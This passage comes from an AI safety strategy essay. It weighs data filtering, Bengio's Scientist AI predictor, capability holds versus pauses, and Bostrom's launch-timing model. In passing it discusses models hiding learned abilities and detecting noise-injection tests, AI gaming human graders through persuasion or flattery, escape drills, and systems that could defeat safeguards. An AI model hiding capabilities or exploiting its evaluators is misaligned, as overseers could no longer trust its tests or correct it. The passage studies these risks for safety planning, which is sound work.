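The hope is that a model trained this way on physics or economics would also reason better about alignment. The roadmap acknowledges that this is capability research and could speed up AI development dangerously. The training could also let a project stop at a lower level of general capability, because the project would no longer be waiting for good judgment to emerge from a larger model. Both effects depend on skills transferring between fields, and if training in physics improves reasoning about alignment, it probably also improves reasoning about how to build stronger AI.

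### Leaving knowledge out

A project could accept that research skills will spread and try to remove the most dangerous knowledge instead. This is most effective during pretraining, when a model learns from a vast body of text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text on dangerous biology did as well as others on general tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training.

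Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other abilities. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the effect grew with model size.

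Removing knowledge from a finished model is much less reliable. Unlearning methods retrain a model until it no longer gives the unwanted answers, but a little more training can bring them back. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried suppressing knowledge earlier, while pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on filtered text, by regularly inserting steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the model's medical knowledge then took over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

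These results look far better than Moonshot's, probably in part because Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training. The subject also matters. Much of biology and medicine consists of facts that a model can't easily work out if it never reads them, whereas hacking depends heavily on reasoning about code, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep.

For a race-free project, filtering should work well against biological weapons, since most alignment research doesn't require virology. It would also make a stolen model less useful to terrorists. The project would have to pretrain a new model at the same level of general capability, but it has time for that. It could also keep a separate, closely guarded model for work on vaccines. Filtering would do much less about automated AI research, because alignment and capability researchers use the same code and mathematics and run many of the same experiments.

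### A predictor without goals

Another proposal is to build a separate system that knows a great deal but has no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, calls his version Scientist AI and founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to develop it. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a system that forms theories about the world and uses them only to answer questions with probabilities.

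The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the chance that it is true. Its developers first sort the training data, labelling measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as a record that a certain person said something at a certain time. If someone wrote that AI systems should resist being shut down, the Predictor would treat this as evidence about the writer, whereas a chatbot trained on the same sentence might learn to imitate it.

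Training then rewards the Predictor only for matching this fixed body of data, never for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates why with a footballer who has to predict the result of his own match. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and playing badly. A system whose training ignores the effects of its answers has nothing to gain from making its predictions come true.

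The Predictor also checks its own answers before anyone sees them. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates how likely releasing this number is to lead to serious harm, compared with giving no answer. If the risk from releasing it is 30%, the system withholds the number. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same check on actions, for instance before an AI agent installs a software patch.

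*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor if several assumptions hold. To cause a disaster, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many questions in a coordinated way, and nothing in its training pushes it toward that pattern. Suppose a disaster required 20 underestimates, each with a 10% chance of occurring by accident. If they were independent, the chance of all 20 occurring together would be 1 in 10²⁰, but if one flaw in training produced all of them, it would be 1 in 10. The safety result therefore depends heavily on training containing no such flaw.

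The proof doesn't cover misuse, ordinary mistakes or hazards that the training data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues list what the data-sorting step must achieve but don't give a finished method for it. Their 2026 result is a theorem, and no experiment yet shows how well a large Predictor would forecast. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia for training and testing the main components at scale.

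If it works, a Predictor could be very useful during a hold. It could estimate whether a training method will make a model deceptive, and people would have less reason to suspect that its answer was slanted. But its knowledge would be general, since LawZero wants it to understand the world as deeply as possible. A system that can forecast the results of alignment experiments can do the same for capability experiments. Bengio and colleagues also accept that people could build it into an agent. Scientist AI is better understood as a way to make a given level of knowledge safer than as a way to keep general capability fixed.

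### How far do skills come apart?

Models with similar overall ability can differ widely in a single skill. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, a promotional article, places Kimi K3 close to the leading closed models in overall intelligence. But K3 failed to take control of the program in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The comparison models that were best at hacking succeeded on an average of 20, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

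So a model can be weak in one area and very strong in others. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that the weakness may not last once the developer adds more general training, although Moonshot's test used different software. A project holding general capability steady wouldn't add general training, but training for alignment research may have the same effect. A model that has learned to diagnose why one training run produced deception can probably also diagnose why another wasted half its computing power.

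According to the roadmap, a decent share of narrow improvements may do more harm than good by raising other capabilities or making misalignment more likely, and the problem is worse if developers publish the methods. This is a difficulty for Plan A, which makes nearly all algorithms public.

Easily scored skills also tend to improve first, and capability research uses more of them. Greenblatt, who co-wrote the roadmap, assumes in one estimate that if AI multiplies the speed of capability labor by a, it multiplies the speed of alignment labor by only a^0.6. Making capability labor 3 times as fast would then make alignment labor 1.9 times as fast, and a 15-fold speedup in capability labor would come with a 5.1-fold speedup in alignment labor.

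The same formula can estimate the value of a successful narrow improvement. Suppose a project holds at systems that make capability labor 15 times as fast, and finds training that raises the exponent from 0.6 to 0.8. Alignment labor would then be 8.7 times as fast. Matching that with the old exponent would require systems that make capability labor 37 times as fast, which would probably be much more dangerous. Nobody knows whether training can raise the exponent that far, but the possible gain is large enough to justify a serious attempt.

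### Philosophy, strategy and persuasion

The skills that matter most may be the hardest to advance separately from general capability. Wei Dai, the commenter mentioned earlier, is a computer scientist who writes about philosophy and AI. He fears that AI will improve at science and programming before philosophy and long-term strategy. He also thinks AI may become persuasive early, and he sees signs of this in chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions.

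He wants an early pause that would end only when developers can build AI competent in both fields. In effect, the pause would be devoted to one group of skills. He thinks later pauses would be easier because people would have better advice about when to stop.

Davidson expects a different order, with AI speeding up philosophy and strategy less than mathematics and programming but more than experimental science. He reasons that most of science and technology has to wait for experiments, while philosophy needs only thought. He concedes that AI won't speed up philosophy at all if it can't do philosophy properly. He doubts that current systems can match human philosophers, though he thinks they are getting closer.

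Davidson is right that philosophy doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments, but people still have to judge the arguments, and that may take longer than an experiment. Dai points out that human judgment is the only known measure of progress in philosophy, and an AI may find it easier to exploit that judgment than to make real progress. More training against human graders could then make the AI more persuasive rather than better at philosophy. The problems with hidden answers are the most promising way to avoid this, if success on them carries over to questions whose answers nobody knows.

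Dai and Davidson also disagree about whether philosophical competence requires more general capability. If it does, holding capability at today's level would never produce it, and the project would have to raise capability further. If it mostly requires better data and grading, the project could improve it without raising capability. The project could test this by spending a year trying to improve philosophical competence with the models it already has.

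### What would show that a skill had advanced separately?

Moonshot's comparison is a useful template because it tested the same system with and without one change. A project should compare at least three versions of a model: the original, one with specialized training, and one with the same amount of general training. It should test each version on alignment problems that were not used in its training, and on problems from AI development.

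Test scores alone could mislead, because training can bring a model closer to a skill without giving it that skill. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much more text a model needed to recover medical knowledge. A project could measure how much more training each version needs to become good at AI development. The project would have to do this on small models or under tight security, because the extra training would create the ability it wants to avoid. The figures below are invented.

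| Version | Alignment problems solved | AI-development problems solved | Further training needed to solve 60% of AI-development problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 40% | 100 days |
| General training | 40% | 50% | 50 days |
| Specialized training, skill stays separate | 50% | 41% | 95 days |
| Specialized training, hidden transfer | 50% | 41% | 30 days |

The last two versions score the same, but only the first would be a safe narrow improvement. A few weeks of training by a thief or a careless employee would turn the second into a much more capable AI developer.

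A model might also hide what it has learned, and one way to check is to add noise to its network, as in *AI 2027*. LawZero lists an experiment in which ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell which sentence researchers had disturbed in this way, often with perfect accuracy. A project therefore shouldn't assume that a model won't notice such a test, though this doesn't mean the model would use the information to cheat.

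Small increases in general capability would also add up over a long hold. If a project made ten narrow improvements and each raised general capability by 0.2 doublings of the time horizon, together they would add two doublings. Present measurements are too imprecise for any single test to reliably detect an increase of 0.2 doublings. The project should therefore compare each new version with the model it had at the start of the hold as well as with the previous version, and count any increase against its safety margin.

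## How should a fixed number of years be divided along the curve?

Suppose a project has ten years to advance its AI by six doublings, each of which doubles the length of the tasks the AI can complete. At the present pace of 3.6 months per doubling, this would take less than two years. The project could use the other eight for one long pause, several short pauses, or slower progress throughout.

### Slowing down or stopping

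The schedules differ most when a problem first appears partway up. The table shows what happens if one appears after the third doubling.

| Schedule | Time to work on the problem before the sixth doubling | Rise in capability during the first two years of that work |
|---|---|---|
| One long stop at the start | 11 months | 3 doublings |
| Two stops of about four years, after the second and fourth doublings | 5 years | 1 doubling |
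| Steady growth | 5 years | 1.2 doublings |
| One long stop at the end | 11 months, then 8 years at the top | 3 doublings |

Davidson thinks that, for the same total delay, slowing down is better than pausing because developers can fix alignment problems as they arise. A long pause at the end also leaves time to fix them, but only if they haven't caused a disaster by then.

*An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes spreading the progress made in 2025 over five to ten years. Governments would start as soon as they could and continue until superintelligence, so nobody would have to decide when to begin or end a pause. By Greenblatt's estimate of the 2025 trend, the length of tasks that models can complete doubled about 2.7 times in a year. If that much progress took ten years, the best public models would go from 27-hour tasks to 175-hour tasks over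 the decade. If it took five, they would reach 1,140 hours in the same decade, which is more than six months of a person's work.

One commenter replied to the post that a slowdown only seems to avoid these decisions, because people who can't tell when it is safe to end a pause also can't tell whether it is safe to keep increasing capabilities. The commenter added that growth provides no useful evidence except that everyone is still alive. That goes too far, since the break-ins of 2026 revealed serious problems without causing a catastrophe. But the commenter was right that a pause is simpler to enforce, and that governments can lift it and let capabilities grow slowly if researchers turn out to need stronger AI.

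Another commenter objected to any steady rate, because capability would keep rising whether or not people understood the systems they had. This commenter wanted capability to rise in steps, with a halt after each until experts broadly agreed that they had a solid scientific understanding of the most powerful systems.

I think this is the best of the three patterns for a race-free project, provided the stops come at natural checkpoints rather than at regular intervals. In the example with two stops, if a problem appears just after the second stop, the project has only about seven months before the sixth doubling. With steady growth, it would have more than three years. To avoid this, a project could stop whenever a serious problem appears. It could also plan stops before it adopts a new kind of AI design, before its systems can do most AI research, and before they can defeat its safeguards.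 Between stops, it should still increase capability in small steps to reduce the risk of overshooting.

### Bostrom's two phases

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) contains the most detailed calculation of when a pause is most valuable. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Waiting may make the surgery safer, but patients die while they wait.

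The simplest version of the model that includes waiting assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. It follows that people should launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400), and λ is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, λ is about 0.105 and the answer is 19%. People would wait eight months if the risk started at 20% and 9.4 years if it started at 50%.

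The model's death rate exaggerates the harm of a short wait. Only about 0.7% of people die each year now, because people with an average of 40 years left to live mostly die later. A rough calculation that starts from the real rate and raises it as people now alive grow older lowers the launch threshold to about 7%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait then grows from eight months to roughly ten years.

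A fuller version splits the time into two phases. In phase 1, before AGI exists, researchers have only weaker systems to study, so safety improves at a moderate rate. Phase 2 starts when developers have AGI but haven't yet released it widely. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at the start of this phase, because researchers can test the real system and get its help. The easy gains then run out. Under one set of assumptions, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

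With those figures, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends a pause of 3.6 months if the risk is 5% when AGI arrives, 1.3 years if it is 20%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Each pause ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of progress ends, so the lengths mostly reflect Bostrom's guesses about how soon the gains run out. A 20% risk would fall to about 10% in the first 1.3 years, and only to 8% after another five years.

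Bostrom also considers a case where people can choose how fast to go through Phase 1. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk is 20%, and safety research reduces it by 5% a year until then. In the model, the best policy is to get to AGI at once if possible and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would accept a risk of about 10% instead of about 8%, and superintelligence would arrive nine years sooner.

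Bostrom's pause resembles a capability hold, but he assumes that an AGI can't cause a catastrophe before people launch it. If AGI is already above the danger threshold, pausing there isn't safe. Bostrom does test what happens if the world becomes more dangerous during the pause. Doubling the death rate shortens the best pause at a 20% risk from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If medical progress instead lowered the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds before launch, the best pause at a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. This matters for Plan A because its systems would be developing cures during the hold.

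The last version of the model adds imperfect safety tests and lets people decide after each one whether to launch or keep waiting. In one case, the average wait rises from 3.9 to 5.1 years because people wait longer when systems fail. In another, it falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years because they launch when systems pass. This supports basing the length of each stop on test results instead of fixing it in advance.

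### Whose lives count?

These calculations count only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but the choice largely determines the model's optimal delay. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive would wait much longer.

Besides the missing generations, Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model mostly measures how long and how well people live, though many people also care about what happens after they die. He thinks most of them would reject a thousand-year life if it came with a substantial risk that AI kills everyone. Bostrom also doesn't address consent, and Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He worries that policymakers will treat the results as recommendations, while Bostrom can always reply that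 he was only working out what one moral view implies.

A commenter found another problem in footnote 21, which says that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of people who die. In Bostrom's simplest model, where the only choice is between launching now and never launching, superintelligence raises average life expectancy as long as the risk is below 97%. If the risk is read as the share of people who die, the model would also favor killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse, because the surviving 3% could at least rebuild.

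Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that average life expectancy would rise even with a 97% risk, not that such a risk is acceptable. Later versions include some of what it leaves out, such as the smaller value people may place on each extra year of a very long life. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. In answer to other critics, he said that the exclusive focus on existing people deserves some weight alongside other moral views, which makes it worth studying separately, but that he doesn't endorse it as a complete moral view.

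The reply answers the charge that Bostrom recommends a 97% risk, but it doesn't make the waiting times a good guide for a project team that also cares about future people. The commenter who raised footnote 21 also recalculated the simple timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In every case, the launch came at least four years later. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

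The objections have less force against the advice on where to pause. If safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, extra time at that point is valuable regardless of whose interests count. But the main reason to hurry through Phase 1 is to save people now alive. A project that gives future generations much weight would go through Phase 1 more slowly and also pause for longer afterward.

### An illustrative comparison

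This example compares an early stop, a hold and a mixture of the two over ten years. All the inputs are invented except Lifland's estimate of how long a deal would last, so the results show how the quantities interact, not what a real project should expect.

Let research go s times as fast as it would with today's models. Let r be the yearly rate at which the period ends, either because the deal collapses or because a catastrophe happens. The chance that work is still going on after t years is e^(−rt), so over at most T years:

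expected research = s × (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

Lifland's 35 to 40% chance of collapse within five years corresponds to about 9 to 10% a year. The example uses the midpoint, 9.4%, for every schedule.

- **Early stop:** The project keeps today's models for ten years, with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year.
- **Hold:** It climbs for two years at a hazard rate of 2%, with research still at today's speed. It then holds for eight years at a hazard rate of 1%, with research three times as fast.
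- **Mixed schedule:** It stops for three years, climbs for two and holds for five. Preparation during the stop halves the hazard rates of the climb and the hold.

For the early stop, r is 0.095, and the formula gives 6.5 years' worth of research instead of ten because the deal may not last. The hold gives 14.8 years' worth. If only research mattered, the hold would be better for any s above about 1.1.

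That comparison treats a catastrophe as if it only interrupted the research. To count it properly, suppose that superintelligence arrives after ten years, or as soon as the deal collapses. The risk of that step starts at 30%, and each year's worth of research at today's speed reduces it by about a tenth:

step risk = 30% × e^(−0.1 × research done)

The 30% puts the totals near the roughly 15% risk that Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours would remain under Plan A.

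| | Early stop | Hold | Mixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected research, in years at today's speed | 6.5 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Chance of catastrophe before the step | 0.6% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Total chance of catastrophe, including the step | 17.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The hold more than doubles the research, but its own dangers cancel the benefit. It does better than the early stop only if research goes at least 3.2 times as fast as it does with today's models. The mixed schedule does best here, but only because its three years of preparation halve the hazards. Without that reduction, its total would be 17.9%, the worst of the three.

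The next table shows how the speed-up at which the hold overtakes the early stop changes with the other inputs.

| Hazard rate during the hold | 10% chance of collapse in five years | 37.5% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1% a year | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 2% a year | Never | 22 | 6.3 |
| 1% a year, and a collapse during the hold makes the step half again as risky | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

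The hazard rate matters much more than the chance that the deal collapses. At a hazard rate of 2% a year with a stable deal, the hold adds more danger than any amount of research could remove. At the higher hazard rates, a fragile deal favors the hold, because fast research achieves more before the collapse and the project spends fewer years exposed to the hazard. This agrees with Lifland's argument for using capable AI while the deal lasts. But a fragile deal counts against holding in the last row, which assumes that a failed hold leaves the world in a worse position than a failed early stop, as Davidson fears.

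The required speed-up also depends on the climb's hazard rate. Halving that rate would lower the speed-up in the main case from 3.2 to 2.4. The example favors the early stop in one respect, because it leaves out the climb a project would still face if it wanted superintelligence after stopping for ten years. Adding a two-year climb at the same hazard rate would raise the early stop's total from 17.3% to about 18.7%, which is worse than the hold. Someone who never wants to build superintelligence wouldn't face that climb, but the whole calculation is irrelevant to them.

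### Moving up is easier than moving down

Stopping too early is usually easier to correct than going too far, because the project can raise capabilities later. A project that goes too far can shut its systems down, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, but it can't recall a stolen model or make researchers forget how they built it. Customers and voters will also want to keep the systems they have. When the American government had two Anthropic models withdrawn in June 2026, they were back within three weeks. Davidson's case in Forethought for holding back on chips relies on the same asymmetry.

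This asymmetry makes it worthwhile to learn more before climbing. In the example above, suppose the hold's hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%. The hold then carries a total risk of 15.6% or 21.5%, which averages 18.5%, so the early stop looks better at 17.3%. If the project could learn the true rate first, it would hold in the safer case and stop early in the other, for an average risk of 16.5%, which is lower than committing to either plan in advance.

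The project can learn part of the answer from escape drills with today's models. Other parts, such as how well a near-human system hides its aims, may become clear only at higher capability levels. Small steps help with these because the project can still stop after each one.

An early stop can also be hard to end. Bostrom warns that people may keep postponing a launch. Even if nobody is procrastinating, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and so may their successors. Competition would normally prevent this, so he is most concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A race-free project would be one or the other. Before stopping, it could reduce the danger by publishing which test results would allow it to resume and a date by which it must review them.
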